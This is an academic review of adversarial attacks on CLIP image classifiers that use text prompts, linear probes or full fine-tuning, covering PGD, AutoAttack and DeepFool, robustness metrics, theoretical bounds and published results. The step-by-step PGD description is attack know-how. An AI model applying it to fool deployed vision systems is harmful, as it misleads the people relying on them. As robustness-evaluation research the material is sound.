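# Adversarial attacks on one CLIP encoder used with text prompts, a linear probe or full fine-tuning

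## One CLIP encoder, three kinds of classifier, and how attacks on them are scored

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that match images with text. OpenAI published it in 2021, and it has become a common starting point for image classifiers. Its image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called a feature vector, works for many tasks with little or no further training. To classify images, a user adds a head that turns the feature vector into one score per class. The head can be built from text prompts such as "a photo of a dog", or it can be a linear probe, which is a linear layer trained on labelled images while the encoder stays frozen. In full fine-tuning, the user retrains the encoder itself.

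Adversarial perturbations are changes to an image's pixels, usually too small for a person to notice, that make a classifier give a wrong answer. No published experiment seems to have run the same attack on all three kinds of classifier built from one CLIP encoder, so separate studies have to be compared to judge how easily each kind is fooled and whether adapting the encoder to a task ever makes it harder to fool. Because those studies differ, a robustness figure means little without the encoder, head, attack and perturbation size used to measure it.

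### Training on image and text pairs

Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. There is one encoder for images and one for text. The image encoder is either a convolutional network (a ResNet) or a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. For an image x it produces a feature vector u(x). A matrix P then projects this vector into a space that images and texts share, and dividing by the length gives the image embedding:

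$$f(x) = \frac{P\,u(x)}{\lVert P\,u(x) \rVert}$$

The text encoder maps a text t to an embedding g(t) in the same space as the image embedding. Both embeddings have length one, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them.

Each training step takes a batch of B pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every caption. The loss for pair i is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\tau f(x_i)\cdot g(t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\tau f(x_i)\cdot g(t_j)}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{\tau f(x_i)\cdot g(t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\tau f(x_j)\cdot g(t_i)}}$$

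where τ is a scale that the network learns along with its weights. The left term falls when the image lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the right term does the same for the caption among the images. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, describe this as a stand-in classification task with B classes, in which the captions are the class labels. That is why a caption can later do the work of a trained class weight.

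### Where each head attaches

For the text-prompt head, the user writes a prompt for each of K classes, embeds the prompts once, and scores an image by

$$s_k(x) = f(x)\cdot g(t_k)$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no weight changes or labelled images. In practice, users average over several phrasings of each prompt; Radford and colleagues combined 80 for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 everyday object classes. Once the prompts are fixed, the text encoder is no longer needed, because its embeddings serve as the weights of an ordinary linear head. An attacker who changes only the image therefore has to consider only the image encoder.

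A linear probe replaces those text embeddings with weights learned from labelled images:

$$s_k(x) = w_k\cdot u(x) + b_k$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, and leaves the encoder unchanged. Papers differ on which vector the probe takes as input. For their ViT encoders, Radford and colleagues used the features before projection into the shared space, u(x) in the formula above, as they state in an appendix. Goyal and colleagues instead used the normalised embedding f(x), as the text-prompt head does. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, also used an embedding in the shared space, since they average the learned head with the text-prompt head, which makes sense only if both act on the same vector.

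In the ViT-B models, u(x) has 768 entries and the shared space has 512, so P discards some directions. A perturbation that moves u(x) along a discarded direction leaves every text-prompt score unchanged but can change the scores of a probe on u(x). Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Robust CLIP* that multiplying an embedding by any positive number leaves its cosine similarities unchanged, whereas rescaling raw features can change a probe's scores. An attack result for "a linear probe on CLIP" may concern a different layer from the text-prompt result printed beside it.

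Full fine-tuning changes the encoder weights too. Writing θ for the retrained weights, the usual version has a learned head:

$$s_k(x) = w_k\cdot f_\theta(x)$$

Training starts from the public CLIP weights and minimises cross-entropy over θ and the head together. Wortsman and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues initialise the head with the text-prompt weights. Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, recommend training a linear probe first and initialising the head with its weights. They proved, in a simplified setting, that starting from a random head distorts the pretrained features, because the lower layers shift to compensate while the head is still learning.

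The retrained encoder can also keep a text-based head:

$$s_k(x) = f_\theta(x)\cdot g_\phi(t_k)$$

φ stands for the text encoder's weights, which some fine-tuning methods update and others keep fixed. Goyal and colleagues update both encoders. They turn each label into a caption, continue training with the contrastive loss from pretraining, and classify new images by comparing them with prompts embedded by the updated text encoder. The choice of loss seems to matter, because accuracy was lower when they used text embeddings as the classification head but trained with cross-entropy, even when they also updated the text encoder. Adversarial fine-tuning, which trains on images perturbed to fool the current model, can keep the text embeddings fixed and retrain only the image encoder. The term "fine-tuned CLIP" therefore covers models with quite different final classification steps.

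### The attack

An attack needs a rule about what the attacker may do. The usual rule for images sets a perturbation size ε and allows every pixel value to change by at most that much. With ε = 4/255, a red, green or blue value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may end up anywhere between 96 and 104. The limit sounds tight, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values and the attacker may set each one separately. Within the limit, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes the loss on the correct label y as large as possible:

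$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients through the head and the encoder. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) uses this setting for CLIP with text prompts, with cross-entropy over the prompt scores as the loss. Attacks on a probe or a fine-tuned model are computed the same way, but the scores come from a different head or different encoder weights, so the gradients differ. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on one model and applies it to another.

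Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack of the field. (Despite the name, it climbs the loss.) It runs as follows:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within ε of it.
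2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each value by a fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: put any value that has moved more than ε from the original back on the limit, and keep all values within the valid range for an image.
5. Repeat from step 2, often for tens of iterations.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

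$$x^{(n+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(n)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(n)}, y)\right)$$

In the earlier example of a value of 100, with a limit of 4 and a step of 1, four upward steps bring the value to 104. If the fifth gradient still points up, the step leads to 105 and the projection returns the value to 104. If the gradient's sign has flipped, the value drops to 103. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size ε. It needs less computation but is usually weaker, because the gradient at the clean image poorly predicts the loss further away.

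Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture holds only if PGD is run well. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many inflated robustness claims to two parts of the standard PGD setup.

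One problem is the fixed step size, which often makes the loss stall early. The other is cross-entropy. When a classifier gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. Multiplying all scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction. The resulting error can be large. One of their test models, trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. A cross-entropy attack at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) lowered this only to 79.67%, which made the model look almost immune, but stronger attacks at the same ε lowered it to 40.22%.

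The same issue arises in CLIP with the scale τ, which multiplies every cosine before the probabilities are computed. Including or omitting τ changes the gradients of the cross-entropy but not the predicted class. Schlarmann et al. and Xing et al. both omit it from their formulas for the text-prompt head, so readers cannot tell from a formula alone which gradients an attack on CLIP followed.

AutoAttack, the remedy that Croce and Hein proposed, runs four attacks with settings that the user does not tune:

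- a version of PGD on cross-entropy that halves its step when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm with a loss built on the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival, divided by a gap between other scores so that rescaling has no effect, and aimed at nine rival classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class;
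- Square Attack, a random search of 5,000 queries that uses no gradients at all.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published defences, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Measured robust accuracy is still only an upper limit on the true value, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. A figure near zero from a simple PGD attack is therefore reliable, but a high figure may only mean the attack was too weak.

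### Two ways of counting the damage

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate looks only at the images that the model classified correctly to begin with, and gives the share that the attack turns into errors. If A is the clean accuracy and R the robust accuracy, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = 1 - \frac{R}{A}$$

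provided the evaluation counts an image that was wrong from the start as wrong under attack.

Suppose one model classifies 60 of 100 clean images correctly and 6 under attack, while another classifies 90 correctly and 9 under attack. The attack breaks 54 of the first model's 60 correct classifications and 81 of the second's 90, so its success rate is 90% against both. Yet the second model has higher robust accuracy, 9% compared with 6%. The two metrics can also rank models in opposite orders. If a model has 60% clean accuracy and 30% robust accuracy, the attack success rate is 50%. A model with 90% clean accuracy and 36% robust accuracy does better on robust accuracy but worse on attack success rate, which is 60%.

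This matters for CLIP because adaptation usually raises clean accuracy. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning raised the ImageNet accuracy of a large ViT encoder from 76.6% to 86.2%. If an attack succeeded on 90% of correctly classified images both before and after fine-tuning, robust accuracy would still rise from 7.7% to 8.6%. Readers therefore need both clean and robust accuracy to tell whether fine-tuning made the model harder to fool.

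Both metrics also become uninformative when the attack succeeds on nearly every image. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) used an iterated gradient attack close to PGD on a ViT-B/16 CLIP encoder with text prompts and on an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same architecture. At ε = 8/255, accuracy was 0% for CLIP and 0.7% for the ordinary classifier. The paper also reports the smallest perturbation that fooled each model, which did differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median was 0.001 for CLIP and 0.004 for the ordinary classifier, or roughly a quarter of one step and one full step out of 255.

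### Robustness to attacks and robustness to new kinds of image

Much of the literature on fine-tuning CLIP uses "robustness" to mean distribution-shift robustness, which involves no attacker. It is accuracy on natural images that differ in kind from the fine-tuning images, such as sketches, sculptures or objects in odd places. Wortsman and colleagues class adversarial examples as synthetic shifts and limit their main study to natural shifts. Their "robust fine-tuning" uses weight interpolation, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, to preserve accuracy on naturally shifted images.

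Their measurements for one encoder, the largest public CLIP ViT (ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels), show how the three versions compare by this standard, with ImageNet as the task:

| Version | ImageNet accuracy | Average over five natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | 76.6% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Linear probe | 85.2% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% | 65.4% |

ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that an older network got wrong, although the A stands for "adversarial". The drop from 77.7% to 65.4% is therefore a loss of robustness to distribution shift, not to adversarial perturbations. Kumar and colleagues found the same tendency across ten distribution-shift datasets, where full fine-tuning scored about 2% higher than linear probing on images from the original distribution and about 7% lower on shifted images.

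Such figures may not indicate how well a model withstands attacks. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) found that, across a large collection of ImageNet models, robustness to synthetic shifts was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

CLIP can be more robust than an ordinary classifier to changes in image style but less robust to adversarial attacks. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the ViT-B/16 encoder with text prompts reached 77.8% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, against 50.9% for the ordinary classifier. Under an attack that only queries the model and estimates gradients from its outputs, at ε = 8/255, CLIP scored 43.5% and the ordinary classifier 75.6%. Some of that gap comes from clean accuracy on ImageNet, which was 66.9% for CLIP and 84.2% for the ordinary classifier.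 Relative to clean accuracy, the attack success rate is still about 35% for CLIP and 10% for the ordinary classifier. These rates are approximate because the attack ran on 1,000 images, while the clean accuracies come from the ImageNet benchmark results.

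## Theory: how much a head can change when the encoder is fixed

If a text-prompt head and a linear probe share one frozen encoder and attacks fool one more easily, the difference comes from the weights each head applies to the same features. A short calculation gives the approximate size of the smallest perturbation that fools a linear head and shows how much a better head could help.

### The smallest successful perturbation

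Let z(x) be whichever feature vector the head receives, and let the scores be s_k(x) = w_k·z(x) + b_k. Take an image x that the classifier labels correctly as class y. Its margin over a rival class j is

$$m_j(x) = (w_y - w_j)\cdot z(x) + b_y - b_j$$

The attack succeeds when the margin over any rival drops below zero. For a small perturbation δ, the margin changes almost linearly with the pixel values:

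$$m_j(x+\delta) \approx m_j(x) + \nabla_x m_j(x)\cdot\delta$$

Under the per-pixel limit ε, the margin falls fastest when every value moves the full ε against the sign of its own gradient entry, a rule that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, derives from Hölder's inequality. Each value then lowers the margin by ε times the absolute size of its gradient entry. The total drop is ε times the sum of those sizes, which is the L1 norm of the gradient. Setting the margin to zero gives the perturbation size needed for rival j, and the smallest of these over all rivals is the answer:

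$$\varepsilon^* \approx \min_{j\neq y}\frac{m_j(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x m_j(x)\rVert_1}$$

The easiest class to reach is the one with the smallest ratio of margin to gradient norm, which is not always the class with the second-highest score. Reaching a class with margin 0.2 and gradient norm 100 takes a perturbation of 0.002, while reaching one with margin 0.3 and gradient norm 300 takes only 0.001. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this ratio to choose which class to target.

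The formula also shows why tiny perturbations work: the small effects of changing many pixels add up. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the gradient entries average 0.00017 in absolute value, changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by 1/255 can lower the margin by about 0.1.

For a classifier that is linear in the pixels, the formula is exact, as Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, point out. A CLIP encoder is far from linear, so the gradient at the clean image may not hold a short distance away. Hein and Andriushchenko obtain a guarantee for nonlinear classifiers by replacing that gradient with the largest one anywhere within a distance R of the image. No perturbation changes the decision if it is smaller than both R and

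$$\min_{j\neq y}\frac{m_j(x)}{\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le R}\lVert\nabla_x m_j(x')\rVert_1}$$

Finding that maximum is hard. They worked it out for networks with one hidden layer and warned that the computation required grows rapidly with depth. DeepFool instead searches for a perturbation that changes the class, recomputing the gradient after each step until it finds one. That perturbation is not guaranteed to be the smallest.

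The first-order estimate is too large if the margin falls more steeply further from the image, and too small if the margin levels off or many pixels are already at the edge of the valid range. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports that first-order predictions closely matched its experiments, but this does not establish how accurate the estimate is for CLIP. The estimate is most useful for separating the head's influence from the encoder's.

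### What the head controls and what the encoder controls

Let J(x) be the Jacobian of the encoder, the matrix that holds the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel value. By the chain rule, the size needed for rival j becomes

$$\varepsilon_j \approx \frac{(w_y - w_j)\cdot z(x) + b_y - b_j}{\lVert J(x)^{\top}(w_y - w_j)\rVert_1}$$

The encoder determines the features z(x) and their sensitivity J(x), while the head determines the weight differences and the biases. Since the weight difference appears in both the numerator and the denominator, a head is more robust if it relies on directions in feature space that distinguish the correct class clearly and change little when the pixels change. Full fine-tuning can change every term.

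Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, separate the two influences more sharply. For perturbations measured by Euclidean length and a head without biases, they prove that the smallest successful perturbation is at least

$$\cos\varphi_j\cdot\frac{\lVert z(x)\rVert_2}{\max_{x'}\lVert J(x')\rVert_2}$$

where φ_j is the angle between the features and the weight difference, and the maximum again runs over a ball around the image. Only the cosine depends on the head. The clean split has a cost, because the norm of J measures the direction in which the features are most sensitive, even if the head ignores that direction. The bound can therefore badly underrate a well-chosen head.

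Multiplying all weights and biases by the same positive constant doesn't change the classifier's decisions. It also doesn't change the ratio of the margin to its gradient, because both scale by the same factor. CLIP's scale τ is such a constant, so it gives no real protection. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class has no effect either, since only differences between classes matter.

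CLIP normalises P u(x) by dividing it by its length, which leaves the order of the text-prompt scores unchanged. The text-prompt classifier therefore makes exactly the same decisions as a linear head on the raw features u(x) with weights Pᵀg(t_k) and no biases, so the most robust linear head on u(x) must be at least as robust as the text prompts. Ordinary probe training isn't designed to find that head, because it minimises the loss on clean images. The true smallest perturbation that changes the text-prompt classifier's decision is the same with or without normalisation, but first-order estimates of it can differ because the length of P u(x) varies with the pixels.

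### An example with two features

Suppose the encoder produces two features, both equal to 1 for a clean image. There is one rival class, and the head has no bias, so a weight difference (h₁, h₂) gives a clean margin of h₁ + h₂. If an attack can shift the features independently by up to a₁ and a₂, the worst margin it can force is

$$h_1 + h_2 - a_1|h_1| - a_2|h_2|$$

The table compares three heads under a weaker and a stronger attack.

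| Head | Clean margin | Worst margin, shifts up to 0.5 and 3 | Worst margin, shifts up to 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | −1.5 | −3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | −2 |

Head (1, 1) has the largest clean margin but fails under the weaker attack because it relies on the fragile second feature. Head (1, 0) gives that feature no weight and stays correct. A head (1, c) stays correct only if c lies between −1/8 and 1/4. These heads span about 21 degrees of the 180 degrees of directions that classify the clean image correctly. Robust heads exist here, but training on clean images does not specifically favor them.

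Under the stronger attack, every head of this kind fails because its worst margin is at most −|h₁| − 2|h₂|, which is negative whatever the weights. A large bias towards the correct class could keep this image correctly classified, but it would make images from other classes easier to misclassify. If the rival class has an image with features (−1, −1), the attack can move both images to (0, 0), where no head of any kind can tell them apart. The encoder therefore sets the same upper limit on robustness for every head, including the average of two heads, and the choice of head determines how far below that limit the classifier falls.

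The example assumes that the attacker can shift the two features separately, but in a real encoder one perturbation moves all the features at once. Suppose the largest shifts are still 2 and 3, but any pixel change that moves the first feature by 2t also moves the second by 3t. Head (3, −2) has a clean margin of 1, and the attack changes it by 6t − 6t = 0. The product Jᵀ(w_y − w_j) in the formula accounts for such cancellations, while adding up the largest shift of each feature ignores them and can make an encoder look more fragile than it is.

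### A bound based on how far the features move

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, measure the encoder's part by the distance that an attack can move the feature vector. They prove that a linear classifier keeps its decision on an image if

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\lVert z(x+\delta)-z(x)\rVert_2 \;<\; \min_{j\neq y}\frac{m_j(x)}{\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert_2}$$

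The right-hand side is the distance in feature space from the image to the nearest decision boundary. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a shift in the features can lower the margin by at most the length of the shift times the length of the weight difference, and it does so only if it points straight at the boundary. The condition is therefore sufficient for robustness but not necessary. In the two-feature example, head (1, 0) fails the condition because the weaker attack can move the features by about 3.04 and the boundary is at distance 1, but the head is still robust to the attack.

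A companion theorem limits the average loss. Let S be the average over n images of the largest feature shift, which Nern and colleagues call the adversarial sensitivity score. For cross-entropy on these images,

$$\text{loss under attack} - \text{clean loss} \;\le\; 2\,\max_k\lVert w_k\rVert_2\; S$$

Adding a sampling term C√(ln(2/ρ)/2n) extends the result from the n images to the whole distribution, with probability at least 1 − ρ. This version requires that the loss never exceeds C and that the images are independent draws that were not used to fit the classifier. Both theorems assume a linear head without biases, but biases would not matter, because they add the same amount to the scores before and after the attack. Both theorems hold regardless of how the encoder was pretrained.

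Nern and colleagues tested the theorems with linear probes on two convolutional encoders, neither of which is a CLIP model. Both encoders were adversarially trained, one on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. The attack was 20-step PGD, with ε = 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder. The bounds in the table are calculated with their formula from the weight norms and sensitivity scores they report.

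| Encoder | Probe task | Measured rise in loss | Bound on the rise | Images that meet the condition | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 8.6 | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.80 | 19.4 | 10.1% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 0.47 | 6.5 | 26.3% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 4.14 | 59.7 | 0.1% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 9.4 | 213 | 0% | 0% |
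| ImageNet | Intel Image | 0.14 | 7.7 | 56.2% | 85.3% |

The bound on the rise in loss held every time but was 12 to 55 times larger than the measured rise. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3, so a permitted rise of 8.6 rules out very little. The condition for single images is more informative. Every image that met it withstood the attack, but it missed most of the robust images in the CIFAR-100 rows. Meeting the condition does not certify robustness in practice, because Nern and colleagues estimated the largest feature shift with PGD, which may miss larger shifts.

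They also found that penalising large weights reduced the rise in loss, and took this as support for regularising the probe. With the CIFAR-100 encoder and CIFAR-10 as the task, the largest weight norm fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46. But shrinking all the weights by a common factor usually reduces the rise in loss without changing any decisions. When divided by the weight norm, the rise was slightly larger with the penalty in five of the six cases, so the benefit may be largely due to scale. The sensitivity score also depends on scale. An encoder whose features are ten times larger would score ten times worse but support equally robust classifiers, because, as Yang and colleagues note, a head can compensate for a uniform rescaling of the features.

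Nern and colleagues found that the score computed before adaptation did not predict robustness after full fine-tuning, which changes the encoder itself. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning of the CIFAR-100 encoder raised the score from 0.98 to 8.93, and robust accuracy dropped to 3.9%, compared with 42.2% for the probe. With the ImageNet encoder, full fine-tuning gave a lower score than the probe (12.6 against 15.7) and higher robust accuracy (38.4% against 15.8%).

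Other work also ties the robustness of a probe to its encoder. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of the same kind, with a contrastive loss between clean and attacked features in place of the average shift. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves, for a simplified data model, that pretraining on clean images can produce features on which a head also trained on clean images is not robust. This is an existence result about the head that clean training selects.

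*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared encoders trained without labels and found that vulnerability on ImageNet correlated strongly with vulnerability after linear probing on other tasks. For the encoder MoCoV3, one attack cut accuracy by 54% on ImageNet and by 56% after probing. This suggests that the encoder accounts for much of the difference in vulnerability between ordinary probes, but it doesn't show how much a head chosen for robustness could gain.

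### A Gaussian model of full fine-tuning

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect full fine-tuning to make a classifier easier to fool. It adapts a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) that extends the two-feature example to many features.

In the original model, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95. There are also d independent weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. One weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all d has mean ηy and variance only 1/d, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d. With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 is enough. An attack that shifts every weak feature by 2η against the label, here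 0.06, changes the mean of the average to −ηy and reduces the accuracy of a head that uses the average to below 1%. A head that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy and keeps it against any shift smaller than 1.

Li and colleagues work with the weak features alone. Their pretrained classifier gives each one a weight of 1/d. Fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of these weights, and k = d stands for full fine-tuning. They write the score as the sum of the old part and the added part, and state that the score times the label has mean η(k+d)/d and variance (k+d)/d². An accuracy of 99% would then require

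$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

As k grows, the required η falls. Li and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning lets the classifier reach high accuracy with individually weaker features, which would make it more vulnerable.

The mean is right but the variance is not. The added weights fall on features that the classifier already uses, so the old and added parts of the score contain the same random values and are not independent. After fine-tuning, k features have weight 2/d and the other d − k have weight 1/d. The variance is therefore

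$$k\cdot\frac{4}{d^2} + (d-k)\cdot\frac{1}{d^2} = \frac{d+3k}{d^2}$$

and the requirement for 99% accuracy becomes

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}$$

For d = 100, the two formulas give the following values.

| Updated weights k | Required η, published formula | Required η, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| 33 | 0.202 | 0.247 |
| 100 | 0.165 | 0.233 |

With the correct variance, full fine-tuning requires exactly the same η as no fine-tuning. At k = d, every weight has doubled, so every score has doubled and the classifier makes the same decision on every input. With η = 0.165, its accuracy would be 95% instead of 99%. Updating only some of the weights makes the requirement stricter by at most 6%, which happens when k is a third of d. Li and colleagues kept the original equation in the version published at the computer vision conference ICCV, where they wrote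 that their measured trends "align well" with the model. Their experiments do not depend on the derivation, but the model cannot explain an effect of k.

The published variance, (k+d)/d², would be correct if fine-tuning put weight 1/d on k additional weak features that the pretrained classifier had ignored, because the two parts of the score would then be independent. A retrained encoder might supply such features, but the theoretical model has no encoder. Its features are fixed, and its "full fine-tuning" changes only the weights of a linear head.

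Even with new features, a lower requirement on η would not make a given classifier easier to fool. By the formula at the start of this section, for any positive weights on the weak features, the average margin is η times the sum of the weights, and the L1 norm of the gradient is that sum. An attack of size η therefore cancels the average margin, however many features there are and however many weights are updated. A lower requirement would let the classifier solve tasks with weaker features, where a smaller attack would be enough.

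The dependence on d still holds after the correction. When a task has more weak features, each can be weaker and the classifier still reaches 99% accuracy, as Tsipras and colleagues had already shown. Their main theorem also holds, since it covers every possible classifier in the original model. If a classifier has clean accuracy 1 − q, its accuracy under an attack of size 2η is at most qp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right 96% of the time on clean inputs has at most 76% accuracy under attack, and one that is right 99% of the time has at most 19%. Fine-tuning could cause the same loss if it raised accuracy above what a task's strong features can support, but a linear probe trained on those features would face the same limit.

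## Direct attacks on the frozen encoder with text prompts and with linear probes

In January 2021, about a week after OpenAI announced CLIP, Fort showed in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* that the public model is easy to fool. CLIP classified 87.37% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when Fort compared them with the names of the ten classes. Fort then chose a wrong class for an image and changed the pixels step by step to lower the cross-entropy for that class. Fewer than 100 steps usually raised its probability above 90%. The post doesn't report a success rate over the test set or the size of the perturbations, so it doesn't show how small they can be.

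Fort also changed the class names after the attack. CLIP classified an airplane image that had been altered to read as "frog" as "toad" when the list contained synonyms. It also matched another airplane, altered to read as "deer", to "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", although such vague descriptions generally worked much less well. New class names act as a new head on the same encoder, so the attack had moved the image embedding to where several heads gave the same wrong answer. Those heads probably had similar weights, since CLIP tends to embed synonyms close together. Fort had also pushed the images far past the decision boundary, and a perturbation that barely crosses it might stop working when the prompt changes.

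### Standard and learned prompts on one encoder

In their benchmark RoZ (Robustness on Zero-shot), Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and with several attacks at a fixed ε of 8/255. They tested public CLIP encoders with the standard 80 prompt phrasings, the same encoders with learned prompts, and ordinary supervised ImageNet classifiers.

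The learned prompts come from a search that starts with "A photo of a", followed by the class name, and repeatedly replaces one of the four words with another that lowers the classification loss on ImageNet training images. The resulting prompts are often odd, such as "lovely picture show the". For ViT-B/32, Wang and colleagues combined 186 learned prompts. The image encoder stays the same, so any change in robustness comes from the head. The learned head is less flexible than a linear probe because its weights have to be outputs of the text encoder.

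The results for ViT-B/32 were as follows. Perturbations are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Measurement | CLIP, standard prompts | CLIP, learned prompts | Supervised ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 63.4% | 65.2% | 78.7% |
| Median smallest perturbation, DeepFool | 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 0.0049 |
| Accuracy at 8/255, one step (FGSM) | 10.2% | 10.1% | 22.0% |
| Accuracy at 8/255, many small steps | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
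| Accuracy at 8/255, queries only, no gradients | 41.0% | 43.7% | 72.0% |

A change of 0.0008 is about a fifth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Saving the image in an ordinary format would round such a change away, but an attacker who may change each value by one full step can make changes about five times as large.

Learned prompts made almost no difference to the smallest perturbation. Allowing for rounding in the published medians, they increased it by between 0 and 27%. On all six CLIP encoders in the benchmark, the medians for learned and standard prompts were within 0.0001 of each other. The medians differed more between encoders. With standard prompts, the median was 0.0002 for a ResNet-50 and 0.0009 for ViT-B/16. Under the attacks that use only queries, learned prompts gave higher accuracy than standard prompts on four encoders and lower accuracy on two.

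Wang and colleagues conclude that the pretrained image features matter much more than the prompts. Their data support this for prompts chosen to classify clean images well. They did not search for prompts that withstand attacks, so the experiment does not show how robust the best head on these features would be.

The median perturbation needed for a successful attack was about six times as large for the supervised model as for CLIP. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the head, because the supervised model has different encoder weights, learned from labelled ImageNet images. Its higher clean accuracy may also inflate the gap, because the medians include images that a model gets wrong without any attack. If those images count as needing no perturbation, 37% of CLIP's values are zero, and its median is the 21st percentile among the images it classified correctly. The supervised model's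 median would be the 36th percentile among its own correctly classified images.

FGSM, the one-step attack, can miss differences in robustness that DeepFool detects. On ResNet-101, FGSM at 8/255 left CLIP and the supervised model with similar accuracy (8.6% and 8.4%), but the median DeepFool perturbation was much smaller for CLIP (0.0003) than for the supervised model (0.0022).

### Smaller perturbations and stronger attacks

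Iterated attacks at 8/255 reduce CLIP's accuracy to zero whatever the prompts, so smaller perturbations are more informative. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked text-prompt classifiers on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using versions of the first two attacks in AutoAttack with 100 steps each.

| Encoder | Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 62.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
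| ViT-B/32 | Average of 13 other datasets | 64.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | Average of 13 other datasets | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The larger encoder, ViT-L/14, classified clean images better but was no harder to fool at these perturbation sizes. Its only nonzero accuracy under attack was 0.1%, on a set of sketches at 2/255.

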